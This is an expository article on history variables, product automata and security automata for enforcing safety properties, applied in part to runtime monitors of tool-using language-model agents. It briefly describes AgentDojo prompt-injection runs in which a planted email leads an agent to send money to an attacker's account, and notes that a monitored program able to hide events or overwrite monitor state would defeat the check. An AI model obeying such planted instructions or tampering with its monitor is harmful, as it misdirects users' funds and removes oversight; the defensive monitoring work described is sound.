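# History variables and product automata: how a rule about sequences becomes a check on each step

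## Traces, safety properties and checks of a single action

History variables and product automata are two techniques from program verification for turning a rule about a sequence of actions into a check that a program can make at every step. A checker can decide whether an action breaks a rule such as "never delete a file" by looking at that action alone. Other rules concern the order of actions or how often an action happens, so the current action may not be enough to decide. Both techniques therefore keep a record of the past. A history variable is an extra variable in the program that stores past events. A product automaton pairs the program with a small machine whose current state sums up the part of the past on which the rule depends.

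*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) gives a minimal example of the difficulty, the rule "no Send after FileRead". The rule applies to mobile code, meaning programs that a computer fetches from elsewhere and runs without fully trusting them. Such a program may read files and send messages, but it may not send a message after it has read a file, because the message could leak the file's contents.

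### Events, traces and properties

An *event* is one recorded step of a system, such as an action, or a tool call with its arguments and result. Let Σ be the set of all events that can occur. In the example, Σ contains FileRead, Send and steps that do not matter to the rule, such as Compute. A *trace* is the sequence of events that a system produces, σ = e₁e₂e₃…, and it may be finite or infinite. A finite trace up to the present is a *history*, h = e₁…eₙ, such as "Send, FileRead, Compute", and Σ* is the set of all histories. Schneider leaves open what counts as a step, which could be a single action, a method call or a whole program state. If the program can send a message in a way that the recorder does not label Send, the file can leave the machine even though the recorded trace satisfies the rule.

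A *property* is a set P of allowed traces. A trace σ satisfies P if σ ∈ P, and a system satisfies P if all of its traces do. For the example:

P = { e₁e₂e₃… : there are no i < j with eᵢ = FileRead and eⱼ = Send }

Each trace passes or fails on its own, whatever else the system might have done. As Schneider points out, some familiar security goals are therefore not properties. "No information flows from x to y" is one example, because whether y reveals anything about x in one run depends on the values that y takes in other possible runs. The rule about Send and FileRead is a property and can substitute for secrecy, but it is cruder because it also stops messages that have nothing to do with the file.

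### Safety properties and invariants

Once a program has read a file and then sent a message, no later good behaviour repairs the breach. A history of this kind is a *bad prefix*: a finite history h such that hτ ∉ P for every continuation τ, even the empty one. "FileRead, Send" is a bad prefix, and so is "Send, FileRead, Compute, Send". "FileRead" alone is not, since the program can still keep silent. A *safety property* is a property whose every violation shows in a bad prefix:

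if σ ∉ P, then σ has a finite prefix h such that hτ ∉ P for all τ

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) explains the definition through the "bad thing" that a safety property rules out. The bad thing must be irremediable and must happen at an identifiable point, which in the example is the first Send that follows a FileRead. *Foundations of Automatic Verification* (Madhukar, 2023) instead starts from a set of finite histories chosen as bad. The traces that begin with none of these histories form a safety property.

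An *invariant* is a simpler property, a condition Φ on single states that holds in every state the system can reach. In symbols, s ⊨ Φ for every reachable state s. "Two processes never use the printer at the same moment" is an example, and checking each reachable state is enough to test it. Every invariant is a safety property. In the notation of Zimmermann's *Verification*, its shortest bad prefixes have the form Φ*(¬Φ), meaning any number of states that satisfy Φ followed by one that does not.

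Not every safety property is an invariant. *Principles of Model Checking* (Baier and Katoen, 2008) gives the example of a cash machine that may pay out only after the customer has entered a correct PIN. This is a safety property, because any violation has a first moment at which money comes out without a correct PIN. It is not an invariant, because the machine's state while paying out is the same whether or not the customer entered a correct PIN first. Similarly, if a program's state while sending a message does not show whether it read a file earlier, no condition on that state can express the file rule. Adding a record of whether the program has read a file to the state makes the rule an invariant.

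### Liveness: what no history can refute

Consider a different sort of rule: every refund is eventually confirmed. Suppose a system has issued five refunds and confirmed none of them. It has not yet broken the rule, because five confirmations could still follow. The same holds for any history whatever: append the missing confirmations, stop there, and the resulting trace satisfies the rule. So the rule has no bad prefixes at all. Alpern and Schneider take this as the definition of a *liveness property*:

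for every history h ∈ Σ* there is a continuation τ with hτ ∈ P

A monitor, which reads events one at a time and gives a verdict, can therefore never establish a violation of such a rule while the system is still running. This difficulty arises in practice with language-model agents, programs in which a language model chooses which tools to call. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents a monitor for such agents and treats this same rule about refunds. After a refund, the monitor marks the obligation as pending, and it can declare a failure only when the session ends and no more events can follow.

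The deadline makes "Every refund is confirmed within ten steps" a safety property, because once ten steps have passed after a refund without a confirmation, no later step can repair the violation. Without a deadline, a step-by-step check can only restrict what happens in the meantime. Schneider shows this with a seller who has taken a customer's money. A monitor can forbid the seller to do anything except deliver the service, but the seller may stop acting, which leaves the monitor nothing to block.

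Many practical rules combine safety and liveness. For example, one of the contracts of Xiao and colleagues requires that an approval occur, which is a liveness property, and that no refund precede it, which is a safety property. Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Schneider later proved that a mechanism that watches a run and halts it can enforce only the safety part.

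### Why a check of the action alone fails

A *memoryless check* allows or blocks a proposed action based on that action alone. It is a function c from Σ to {allow, block}. A *stateful check* also uses a stored monitor state. It consists of a set M of monitor states with a starting state m₀, a decision function d from M × Σ to {allow, block}, and an update function u from M × Σ to M that computes the next monitor state. For the file rule, "block every Send" is a memoryless check, while "block Send if the monitor state records that the program has read a file" is a stateful one.

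Now take any memoryless check c and compare two histories:

h₁ = Send

h₂ = FileRead, Send

The rule allows h₁, while h₂ is a bad prefix. Both end in the same action, Send, and c receives only that action, so it returns the same verdict on both. If c(Send) = block, the check stops a harmless message in h₁. If c(Send) = allow, it lets through the forbidden message in h₂.

A check that stands in front of the program can avoid this only by blocking FileRead, so that h₂ never arises and every Send is harmless. But then it forbids reading, which the rule permits. Randomizing the check does not help either. If c blocks Send with probability p, it wrongly stops the message in h₁ with probability p and wrongly passes the message in h₂ with probability 1 − p, so the two error rates always add up to 1. The proof does not depend on how capable c is, so it also applies to an expert or a very strong model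 that is given only the last action.

The same two-line proof applies to many other rules. *LEANGUARD* (2026), which describes a rule checker for tool-using agents, includes two of them: an agent may write to a resource only after reading it, and it may make a certain change at most once, even if it retries after an unclear response. For example, a ban on repeated refunds allows "Refund" but not "Refund, Refund", although both traces end in the same action.

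### What a memoryless check can enforce, and what overblocking costs

Let A be the set of events that a memoryless check allows. The check lets a trace through without a block exactly when every event in the trace is in A. The properties that memoryless checks can enforce exactly are therefore those that ban a fixed set of events, wherever they occur in a trace, and require nothing else.

The class of rules that need no memory is larger than it may sound, because an event includes its arguments. "No refund above $42", which also appears in an example by Xiao and colleagues, bans certain events and so needs no memory. "No refund before approval" requires the check to remember whether approval was given. Access control needs no memory as long as the list of permitted operations stays fixed. Once users can grant and revoke rights during the run, the check has to store who currently holds which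 right.

*Access Control By Tracking Shallow Execution History* (Fong, 2004) orders classes of policies by the information a monitor must track to enforce them. The full history is at the top, and memoryless monitors, which have a single state, are at the bottom. The ordering is strict, so a monitor that can distinguish more histories can enforce more policies.

A memoryless check can still enforce the file rule by enforcing a stricter one, such as "never send". This fully meets the safety requirement. Schneider notes that enforcing any stronger policy also enforces the original, and that the extreme case is a policy that allows no execution at all. Baier and Katoen similarly remark that a system can easily fulfil a safety property by doing nothing. The drawback becomes visible only when one counts the harmless actions that the check blocks.

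In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an attacker hides instructions in the material that an agent reads. Two of the banking runs consist of the same three calls: read the inbox, look up past transactions, send money. In the legitimate run, the money goes to a supplier whose account number appears among the past transactions. In the attacked run, it goes to an account number that appears only in a planted email. The final calls contain different account numbers, but nothing in a number marks it as an attacker's, and the same number would be unremarkable if the lookup had returned it.

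On the banking runs of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, a rule that reacts only to the type of action flagged 79.2% of the successful attacks and 44.0% of the harmless runs. A history rule, which flags only payees without an earlier record in the account data, flagged 70.0% and 24.0%. There were only 25 harmless runs, so false alarms fell from 11 to 6, and the reported 95% intervals for the two rates overlap widely. A larger comparison, across 700 harmless banking runs from all the models in the collection, is more convincing. The history rule can only remove alarms that the cruder rule raises, and it removed 75 on those runs. It also removed some true alarms, but on the GPT-4o runs the ratio of the detection rate to the false-alarm rate still rose from 1.80 to 2.92.

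A check can keep state and still fail to enforce a rule about past actions. Fong gives the example of stack inspection, a Java virtual machine mechanism that decides whether to permit an operation by looking at the procedures currently running. Its state can grow without limit, yet it cannot enforce "b should be disallowed if a has already occurred", which is the file rule with a for reading and b for sending. Suppose a program calls a procedure that reads a file, returns from it, and then sends a message. By then the reading procedure has left the stack, and the stack looks just as it would if the program had never read the file. One stored bit recording whether the program has read a file would be enough to catch the violation.

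A check can therefore rule on one action at a time and be exact, provided that its stored state distinguishes the histories that the rule distinguishes. The defect is judging without the relevant past. The same applies to an approver, a person or model that accepts, rejects or scores an agent's actions one at a time, and this leads to testable predictions. An approver who sees the transfer together with the earlier lookup should make fewer mistakes than one who sees only the transfer. Where mistakes persist, the cause should often be that the record leaves out relevant earlier actions or that the history is too large to keep.

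## History variables: storing the past in the present state

A history variable records past events but never influences what the system does. Adding one therefore leaves the system's behaviour unchanged, so any property of the extended system's events also holds for the original.

### The rule for adding a history variable

Describe a system by its possible starting states and its possible steps. A step leads from a state s to a state s′ and produces an event e. Write h for the value of the new variable before a step and h′ for its value afterwards. The rule has three parts:

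1. Give h an initial value h₀.
2. At every step, compute the new value from the old value and the event: h′ = f(h, e).
3. Leave the system's own steps alone. No condition that decides whether a step can happen may mention h, and neither may an assignment to any other variable.

*Revisiting Auxiliary Variables* (Merz, 2017) gives the example of a step counter, which starts with h = 0 and sets h′ = h + 1 at each step.

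Lamport and Merz (2017), in *Auxiliary Variables in TLA+*, state the rule for TLA+, a language that describes a system by one formula for its starting states and another for its steps. They add an equation for h to the first formula and an equation for h′ to each kind of step in the second. The right-hand side of the equation for h′ may use h and the old and new values of the system's variables, but not h′ itself, because an equation such as h′ = h′ + 1 has no solution and would make the step impossible. These conditions concern only how the formulas are written, so a reader can confirm that h is harmless without understanding what the system does.

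### Why the system behaves as before

Adding h must not create new runs of the system. This requirement is met because each step of the extended system consists of an original step together with an assignment to h, so deleting h from every state of any extended run leaves a run of the original system.

Adding h must not remove runs either. Given any run of the original system with events e₁, e₂, e₃, …, we can start with h₀ and compute h₁ = f(h₀, e₁), h₂ = f(h₁, e₂), …. Because f supplies a value at every step, h can never block a step, and the result is a run of the extended system. Lamport and Merz (2020) use this induction in *Prophecy Made Simple* to show that the two systems are equivalent.

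Abadi and Lamport (1988), in *The Existence of Refinement Mappings*, prove the same result from weaker conditions that do not require a function f. If the original system can step from s to s′, then the extended system, starting from s with any value h that can accompany s, must be able to step to s′ with some value h′. The choice of h′ may be arbitrary. The remaining conditions are that the starting states correspond, that every extended step is an original step or leaves the original state unchanged, and that the liveness requirements stay the same.

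Under these conditions, a history variable can record what the system does but cannot restrict it. Suppose a designer adds the condition "Send can happen only if h contains no FileRead". The extended system can no longer send after a FileRead, although the original could, so h is no longer a history variable. It is now the state of a stateful check, which deliberately changes the system's behaviour. The record and its updates are the same in both cases, but a proof that the system with this condition never leaks a file does not carry over to the system without it.

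### Every safety property becomes an invariant

Now let h be the complete record. It starts as the empty list, and every step appends its event:

h₀ = ⟨⟩ and h′ = Append(h, e)

Let P be a safety property and Bad the set of its bad prefixes. The general theorem is:

*A system satisfies P if and only if "h ∉ Bad" is an invariant of the extended system.*

The proof uses the fact that h always equals the history so far. This is true because both start empty and each step adds the same event to both.

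Suppose that the system satisfies P, but that the extended system can reach a state in which h is a bad prefix. Deleting h from the run that leads there gives a run of the original system whose history is that bad prefix. No matter how the run continues, its trace violates P, which contradicts the assumption.

For the other direction, suppose that h ∉ Bad in every reachable state, but that the system has a trace σ outside P. Because P is a safety property, σ has a bad prefix e₁…eₙ. Add h to the run that produced σ. After n steps, h equals e₁…eₙ, so the extended system has reached a state with h ∈ Bad, which again is a contradiction. ∎

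Only the second direction needs P to be a safety property. A liveness property, such as the rule about confirming refunds, has no bad prefixes, so h ∉ Bad is true in every state of every system, including systems that never confirm anything.

The first direction assumes that the system can complete every partial run. This can fail if a description includes liveness requirements that some partial runs can no longer meet. The extended system could then reach a bad history that belongs to no complete trace. The problem does not arise for descriptions whose liveness requirements rule out no partial run, which Abadi and Lamport call *machine closed*.

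*A Science of Concurrent Programs* (Lamport, 2025) presents the theorem using a list of past states instead of past events. An earlier version of the idea appeared in the 1977 paper that introduced safety and liveness, which asserted that extra variables can turn any safety property into an invariant, according to *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 2024). The claim became obvious once computer scientists had a rigorous definition of safety.

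The theorem covers every safety property, because the proof uses nothing about Bad except its definition. Bad need not even be regular, meaning recognisable by a finite automaton. For example, "Never send more messages than the user has approved" is a safety property for which Bad is not regular. The theorem guarantees that the current state contains all the information needed to decide whether a given history belongs to Bad, but not that a computer can make that decision.

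The drawback is that the list grows by one entry at every step. With three kinds of event, there are about 3.5 billion possible lists after 20 steps. Adding h turns even a system with a handful of states into one with infinitely many, so a tool that tests an invariant by visiting every reachable state may never finish.

When h is used only in a proof, its growth takes up no memory because, as Lamport and Merz point out, engineers have to implement only the system's own variables. A monitor that runs beside the system has to store h, so a smaller record saves memory and time.

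Long lists also lead to unwieldy conditions. A rule about the order of two actions is short when written as a condition on a list, but a condition that captures everything a realistic program may do would be far longer. Lamport considers using the theorem to show that one program satisfies the safety part of another, but says he has never seen anyone do it and doubts it would work for any but the simplest programs.

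### The file rule with a list and with one Boolean

For the rule "no Send after FileRead", the theorem gives this invariant on the full list:

there are no positions i < j with h[i] = FileRead and h[j] = Send

Most of the list is irrelevant to the rule. A Boolean r, meaning "the program has read a file", can take its place:

r₀ = false and r′ = r ∨ (e = FileRead)

The new invariant must also refer to the action that the program has just taken. Let *last* be the most recent event. The program's state may already show it, and if not, a second history variable can hold it. The invariant is then:

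last = Send ⇒ r = false

Lamport gives an example of the same form, in which a variable x must equal 1 before it can equal 2. A Boolean h starts as false and becomes true after x has been 1, and the invariant is (x = 2) ⇒ h.

The two versions of the file rule behave as follows on a run that breaks it:

| Event | h as a list | r | Condition on the list | Condition on last and r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
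| (start) | ⟨⟩ | false | true | true |
| Send | ⟨Send⟩ | false | true | true |
| FileRead | ⟨Send, FileRead⟩ | true | true | true |
| Compute | ⟨Send, FileRead, Compute⟩ | true | true | true |
| Send | ⟨Send, FileRead, Compute, Send⟩ | true | false | false |
| Compute | ⟨Send, FileRead, Compute, Send, Compute⟩ | true | false | true |

Both conditions fail at the forbidden Send, and one failure is enough to show that the system breaks the rule. In the final row, the condition on `last` and `r` is true again because the latest event is harmless. A checker that examines only the final state would find the violation in the list but miss it with the Boolean. The smaller record works only if the checker examines every step or the record also stores whether a violation has occurred.

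The Boolean also makes it possible to prove that a program obeys the rule without reasoning about whole sequences. Lamport and Merz describe the standard method for proving an invariant. One shows that it is true in every starting state, and that if it is true before a step, it is true after the step. Suppose that a program closes its network connection whenever it reads a file, never reopens it, and can send only while the connection is open. The condition to prove is:

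(r ⇒ the connection is closed) ∧ (last = Send ⇒ r = false)

At the start, r is false and the program has sent nothing, so both parts hold. A FileRead sets r to true and closes the connection. A Compute changes neither r nor the connection. A Send can happen only while the connection is open, so r is false by the first part, and the second part holds after the Send. These are all the cases, so the proof covers runs of any length.

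The first part of the condition is necessary for the argument, because knowing only that no forbidden Send has happened so far does not rule out a forbidden Send at the next step.

In his notes on *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (1977), Lamport objects to using history variables in proofs. He argues that what a program does next depends on its current state and not on its history, so a proof that relies on a history variable does not give the real reason the program works. He allows an exception where the correctness condition is itself about history, as the file rule is. In the example, r is there because the rule mentions the past, but the program obeys the rule because the connection is closed. The objection is good advice about how to find a proof, but it does not affect the theorem.

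### When a summary can replace the list

The Boolean r is a *summary* of the history. A function g defines the summary by mapping each history h to a value g(h) in some set M of monitor states. A check that uses g(h) instead of the full history gives the same verdicts if g meets two conditions.

- *Update*: the next summary follows from the present summary and the next event. There is a function u such that g(he) = u(g(h), e) for all h and e.
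- *Verdict*: the summary and the proposed event determine whether the event breaks the rule. There is a function d such that, for every h that is not yet a bad prefix, d(g(h), e) = block exactly when he is a bad prefix.

To see that these conditions suffice, start the check with the summary of the empty history and apply u after each event. By the update condition, the check always holds g(h) for the current history h. By the verdict condition, the first event that d blocks is the first that would complete a bad prefix. (The empty history must not itself be bad, which only means that some trace satisfies the rule.)

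For the file rule, g(h) is true if h contains a FileRead. The update function is u(r, e) = r ∨ (e = FileRead), and d blocks e when r is true and e is Send. The verdict condition requires correct decisions only while the rule has not yet been violated, so one Boolean is enough for a check that stops the first violation.

A different Boolean for the same rule, "the latest event was a FileRead", satisfies the update condition because the next event alone determines its next value. But it fails the verdict condition, because it is false after both "Compute" and "FileRead, Compute", while the rule allows a Send after the first history and forbids it after the second.

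The update condition rules out other records. Lamport and Merz describe a system that receives numbers and displays the average of all of them so far. One version stores the whole list, while the other stores only the sum and the count, and both display the same values. The average alone would not be enough, because it is 2 after the input 2 and also after the inputs 2, 2. If the next input is 5, the new average should be 3.5 in the first case and 3 in the second. The average and the count together are enough, and Lamport uses this pair in a later version of the example, where the new average is (avg × num + inp) / (num + 1).

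Lamport and Merz give a similar example in which a server reports whether each new integer is the largest so far, the smallest, both or neither. The server could store the growing set of all past inputs, but the minimum and maximum are enough. These two numbers can still be arbitrarily large. If M is finite, as it is for r, the summary is a finite automaton.

A summary permanently discards information. For example, the minimum and maximum of a set of past inputs are not enough to reconstruct the set. This loss does not affect a check, because the verdict never depends on the missing information. It does complicate proofs that compare two descriptions of a system, which are one of the settings in which computer scientists developed history variables.

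### Concurrent programs, refinement and prophecy

The earlier use was in proofs about concurrent programs, in which several processes run at the same time. Lamport mentions a small example in which two processes each add 1 to a variable x and stop. If x starts at 0, it should end at 2. Looking only at x and one process is not enough to prove this, because x may be 0 or 1 when that process takes its turn, depending on whether the other has finished. One remedy is to add variables y and z, both initially 0. One process sets y to 1 in the same indivisible step that increases x, and the other does the same with z. Then x = y + z holds throughout, and at the end y = z = 1, so x = 2.

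Owicki and Gries (1976), in *An Axiomatic Proof Technique for Parallel Programs I*, gave a general rule for such *auxiliary variables*. They may appear only in assignments to auxiliary variables, so they never affect a test or the value of a real variable. Once the proof is complete, one can delete all these assignments, and any proven result that does not mention the deleted variables still holds for the original program. Owicki and Gries wrote that such variables typically record the history of execution or show which part of the program is running. They noted that many people had recognised the need independently, and that the earliest reference they had found was to work by Clint.

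History variables were later used in proofs of *refinement*, which show that an implementation produces only behaviour that a more abstract specification allows. A *refinement mapping* assigns to each state of the implementation a state of the specification with the same externally visible part. It must take starting states to starting states, take each step to a step of the specification or to no change, and respect any liveness requirements. For the safety part, such a mapping reduces a claim about whole sequences to claims about single states and steps.

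A mapping may not exist even when the implementation is correct. Suppose the specification of the server above stores the set of all inputs, while the implementation stores only the minimum and maximum. The mapping would have to compute the set from these two numbers, which is impossible. Lamport and Merz solve this by adding to the implementation a history variable h that collects the inputs, and mapping the specification's set to h.

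History variables are not always enough for refinement. According to Lamport's account of his work with Abadi, Jim Saxe found a simple counterexample, and Lamport responded by devising *prophecy variables*, which predict the future. In one example from Abadi and Lamport's paper, a system displays ten arbitrarily chosen values. The specification chooses all ten before displaying any, whereas the implementation chooses each one as it is displayed. An observer sees the same behaviours either way. But at the start, the specification's state contains ten values that the implementation has not yet chosen, and no record of the past can supply them. A prophecy variable added to the implementation holds a guess of these values in advance, and the refinement mapping uses that guess.

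Adding a prophecy variable, which predicts future steps, can remove runs from a system, while adding a history variable cannot. Abadi and Lamport describe a machine that counts upwards and may stop at any number or never. If we add a variable that predicts, as a natural number, how many steps remain, the machine can no longer count forever, because no natural number is the right prediction for that run. They therefore require each state to have only finitely many possible predictions. History variables need no such restriction, since every run has a first state from which to compute the record. The original prophecy variables were also hard to use in practice. Lamport and Merz report that they never managed to define one for a realistic example, and they propose a simpler kind that predicts which of several actions will happen next.

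Checking a safety property requires no predictions, because whether a history is a bad prefix depends only on its events and the rule. A bad prefix violates the rule "whatever follows", so the verdict is the same for every possible continuation. Refinement needs prophecy when a specification makes hidden choices before their effects become visible. Checking a property doesn't, because a property is only a set of allowed traces and contains no hidden choices.

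One can also check a safety property by refinement without using prophecy variables. In the forum discussion *Proving Prefix Safety Properties*, Merz (2020) wrote the rule "x equals 1 at most once" as a small specification with a Boolean, hasBeenOne. If the Boolean is true, the next value of x must not be 1. In the same discussion, Leslie Lamport (2020) described comparing a system with such a specification as the standard way to verify a safety property in TLA, the logic behind TLA+. The past values of x determine hasBeenOne, so a history variable in the system is enough to construct the refinement mapping.

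## Product automata: replacing the full record with a finite state

A summary of the past that can take only finitely many values is the state of a finite automaton. Before a program runs, engineers can combine this automaton with a model of the program and search every state the combination can reach. While the program runs, a monitor can store the automaton's current state and consult it before each event.

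### A finite automaton for the bad prefixes

A *finite automaton* A has a finite set Q of states, a starting state q₀, a set F ⊆ Q of *accepting* states, and a transition function δ that gives a next state δ(q, e) for every state q and event e. It reads a history h event by event, starting in q₀ and ending in a state written δ*(h), and it accepts h if δ*(h) ∈ F. A *regular safety property* is a safety property for which some finite automaton accepts exactly the bad prefixes, so acceptance by that automaton means that the history has broken the rule.

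For "no Send after FileRead", three states are enough:

| State | Meaning | After FileRead | After Send | After Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q₀ | no file read yet | q₁ | q₀ | q₀ |
| q₁ | file read, rule intact | q₁ | q_F | q₁ |
| q_F (accepting) | rule broken | q_F | q_F | q_F |

The states q₀ and q₁ correspond to the two values of the Boolean r. No event leads out of q_F, so the automaton also records a past violation, which r alone did not. A checker can now determine from the final state alone whether a violation occurred.

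*Model Checking Regular Safety Properties* (Katoen, 2007) uses the more general *nondeterministic* automaton, which may have several possible next states for the same event and accepts a history if at least one possible run ends in F. Nondeterministic automata still recognize only regular properties, because a deterministic automaton can track the set of states that the nondeterministic one might be in. But n states have 2ⁿ subsets, so the deterministic automaton may be exponentially larger.

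Every invariant is regular. An automaton that can read the relevant facts about each system state needs only two states, one for "the condition has held so far" and an accepting one for "it has failed". Not every safety property is regular, as Kfoury (2018) notes in *Regular Safety Properties*. The earlier rule about approved messages is not regular, because checking it requires a count that can grow without limit.

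### The product and the reachability theorem

Let a system have a set S of states, a set I ⊆ S of starting states, and steps s –e→ t, each of which leads from a state s to a state t and produces an event e. The *product* of the system with A is the following machine:

- Its states are the pairs (s, q) with s ∈ S and q ∈ Q.
- Its initial states are the pairs (s₀, q₀) with s₀ ∈ I.
- It has a transition (s, q) –e→ (t, δ(q, e)) for every system step s –e→ t and every q ∈ Q.
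- The label of (s, q) is q, so a condition on labels concerns only the automaton's state.

In Katoen's version, the automaton reads labels on the system's states instead of events on its steps. It must therefore read the starting state's label before the system moves, so it has already made one transition when the product starts. The two versions otherwise work the same way.

The automaton's state is a history variable updated by δ, so the product has the same runs as the system, with one extra component in each state.

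*Let P be a regular safety property and A a finite automaton that accepts exactly the bad prefixes of P. The system satisfies P if and only if no reachable product state (s, q) has q ∈ F.*

The proof builds on the theorem about the full record. After any product run with history h, the automaton component is δ*(h), because both start at q₀ and each event changes both in the same way. This component is in F exactly when h is a bad prefix. The product can therefore reach a state with q ∈ F exactly when the system has a run whose history is a bad prefix. By the earlier theorem, the system has no such run if and only if it satisfies P. ∎

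The earlier theorem assumes that the system can complete every partial run. Katoen guarantees this by considering only systems in which every state has a next step.

The full record made the extended system infinite, but if S and Q are finite, the product has at most |S| · |Q| states, and a search can visit them all. The search starts from the initial states, follows every transition and marks the states it has seen. If it reaches a state with q ∈ F, the path to that state is a counterexample that an engineer can replay. If it finds no such state before running out of new states, the system satisfies the rule.

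The check needs time and memory at most proportional to the size of the system multiplied by the size of the automaton, where Katoen counts both states and transitions as size. It can need much less. In Katoen's example of a traffic light, the system has four states, and the automaton for "red may come only directly after yellow" has three. The product can reach only four of the twelve possible pairs.

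This search is simpler than the one for general temporal properties. A violation of a liveness property, such as a refund that nobody ever confirms, appears only in an infinite run, so a tool has to look for a cycle the system can repeat forever. Kupferman and Vardi (2010), in *Model Checking of Safety Properties*, point out that searching for such cycles is often infeasible on large systems. For a safety property, a tool can look for a finite path instead, which is often a more helpful error report.

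### Two small programs

Suppose a program has a single state s, in which it can perform FileRead, Send or Compute forever. Its product with the automaton for the file rule has three states: (s, q₀), (s, q₁) and (s, q_F). From (s, q₀), Send and Compute lead back to the same state, while FileRead leads to (s, q₁). From there, Send leads to the violating state (s, q_F), so the search finds the two-step counterexample "FileRead, Send".

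Now consider a program that disables Send once it has read a file. It has two states, s and t. In s it can perform all three actions. FileRead takes it to t, and Compute and Send leave it in s. In t it can perform only FileRead and Compute, which both leave it in t.

From (s, q₀), Send and Compute lead back to (s, q₀), and FileRead leads to (t, q₁). From (t, q₁), FileRead and Compute lead back to (t, q₁). The search ends here, having reached two of the six possible product states and followed five transitions. Neither state contains q_F, so the program obeys the rule in runs of any length.

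The earlier proof by hand needed an extra condition linking the Boolean r to the program's own state. The search finds the corresponding fact automatically. In the reachable set {(s, q₀), (t, q₁)}, the program is in t whenever the automaton is in q₁. A Send from (s, q₁) would break the rule, but the search shows that the program never reaches that pair.

### Running the automaton beside a live program

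The same automaton can run beside a program for which nobody has a model. The monitor stores one automaton state q, which is initially q₀, and repeats three steps:

1. Read the event e that the program proposes.
2. Look up p = δ(q, e).
3. If p ∈ F, halt the program. Otherwise, allow the event and replace q with p.

Suppose the program with the single state s proposes Send, FileRead, Compute and Send. The monitor allows the first Send and stays in q₀. It moves to q₁ at FileRead and stays there during Compute. The second Send would take it to q_F, since δ(q₁, Send) = q_F, so the monitor halts the program before the message leaves. The monitor only ever stores q₀ or q₁, so one bit is enough.

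A monitor must learn of an event at least one step before it happens, because otherwise it cannot intercept a bad one (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006, *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms*).

Schneider observes that a program need not report events that would leave the automaton's state unchanged, so the monitor often needs to receive very few events. For the file rule, the program need report only FileRead in q₀ and only Send in q₁. The program must not be able to tamper with the filter that drops the other events, or it could hide relevant events from the monitor. It also must not be able to overwrite the monitor's stored state.

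A search checks every possible run, but it needs a finite model that matches the program. A monitor needs no such model, but it checks only the current run and may halt the program in the middle of useful work. If a search has already shown that a program obeys the rule, as with the two-state program above, a monitor will never halt it unless the model was wrong.

For language-model agents, the size of S usually decides the choice. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of specification and enforcement methods, reports that exhaustive model checking runs into state explosion at realistic task scales. It rates runtime monitors as the most practical option, although they give guarantees only for one step or a short horizon. Such monitors can still enforce rules that depend on much earlier events. For example, the one-bit monitor for the file rule catches a Send no matter how long ago the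 program read the file.

### Security automata and the limits of halting

Schneider's general model of such a monitor is the *security automaton*. It has a countable set of states, a set of initial states, a countable set of input symbols and a transition function that can give several possible next states. The monitor tracks the set of states the automaton could currently be in. If the next event would make this set empty, the automaton rejects the event and the monitor halts the program.

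The security automaton for the file rule has only the states q₀ and q₁. It needs no q_F, because it has no transition for Send from q₁, and a missing transition counts as a rejection.

A security automaton may have infinitely many states, so it can express rules that are not regular. Schneider's example is a rule that a variable x must always equal the sum of its earlier values. To enforce it, the monitor has to store a sum that can grow without limit. Schneider expected that practical security policies would need only modest memory.

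By Schneider's theorem, if a monitor can only watch a run and halt it, every property it enforces exactly is a safety property. A monitor enforces a property exactly if it leaves every permitted trace alone and every trace it lets through satisfies the property.

The reasoning is short. Let P be the property and σ a trace outside P. The monitor must halt σ at some finite point, when it has seen a history h that includes the proposed event. It knows nothing about the future, so it halts every trace that begins with h. Because it never halts a permitted trace, no trace in P begins with h. So h is a bad prefix. Every violation of P therefore shows in a bad prefix, which is the definition of a safety property. ∎

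The refund rule shows what goes wrong for other properties. While a refund is unconfirmed, the monitor cannot safely let the program continue, because the program might stop before the confirmation. But it cannot halt the program either, because the confirmation might be the next event.

The converse of the theorem is false: some safety properties have no monitor that can enforce them by halting. There are several reasons.

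Halting a program may not prevent a violation. Schneider considers the rule that nobody may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. This is a safety property, since a wait that is already too long cannot become shorter. But a monitor can stop the program but not the clock, so the wait can still exceed the limit. If the limit is a number of execution steps instead, halting does prevent the violation. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* builds this difference into the theory by separating events that a monitor can control from events that it can only observe.

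The monitor may also be unable to compute the verdict. Hamlen and colleagues credit Viswanathan with adding the requirement that the test for finite histories be decidable. Regular safety properties always meet this requirement, because a finite automaton checks a history with one table lookup per event.

Finally, the monitor's own response may break the rule. Hamlen and colleagues treat the end of a program as an event. "The program must perform e₁ before it ends" is then a safety property, because an end without an earlier e₁ is a bad prefix. A monitor that can only end the program cannot enforce this rule, because halting a program that tries to end too early produces the event the rule forbids. Hamlen and colleagues conclude that the class of policies in Schneider's analysis, even with the decidability requirement, is only an upper bound on what monitors can enforce.

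*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) shows that if halting adds no event to the trace, monitors that can only halt enforce exactly the safety properties that have a decidable test for finite histories and allow the empty trace. The empty-trace condition excludes only the safety property that forbids everything. This result is consistent with the example about ending a program. If the end is not an event, "the program never ends" is a liveness property, because any finite history could continue forever. Halting cannot enforce it in either model.

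The converse does hold for a checker that can refuse individual actions without side effects. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) studies gates that decide on an agent's tool call before it takes effect, possibly irreversibly. Such a gate can enforce a policy exactly if and only if the policy is a safety property that permits at least one trace and the gate's type of automaton can recognise the permitted histories. The theorem assumes that the gate can block every action, that blocking has no outside effect, and that the gate receives correct answers to questions such as "does this email contain personal data?". These assumptions remove the obstacles to the general converse. The last is the hardest to satisfy when another language model supplies the answers.

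### Edit automata

A monitor that can do more than halt a program can enforce some properties that are not safety properties. Ligatti and colleagues model such monitors as *edit automata*. For each proposed action, an edit automaton chooses a new state and either inserts an action of its own into the output or suppresses the proposed action. These two operations are enough to accept an action, by inserting a copy and then suppressing the original, and to halt a program, by suppressing everything that follows.

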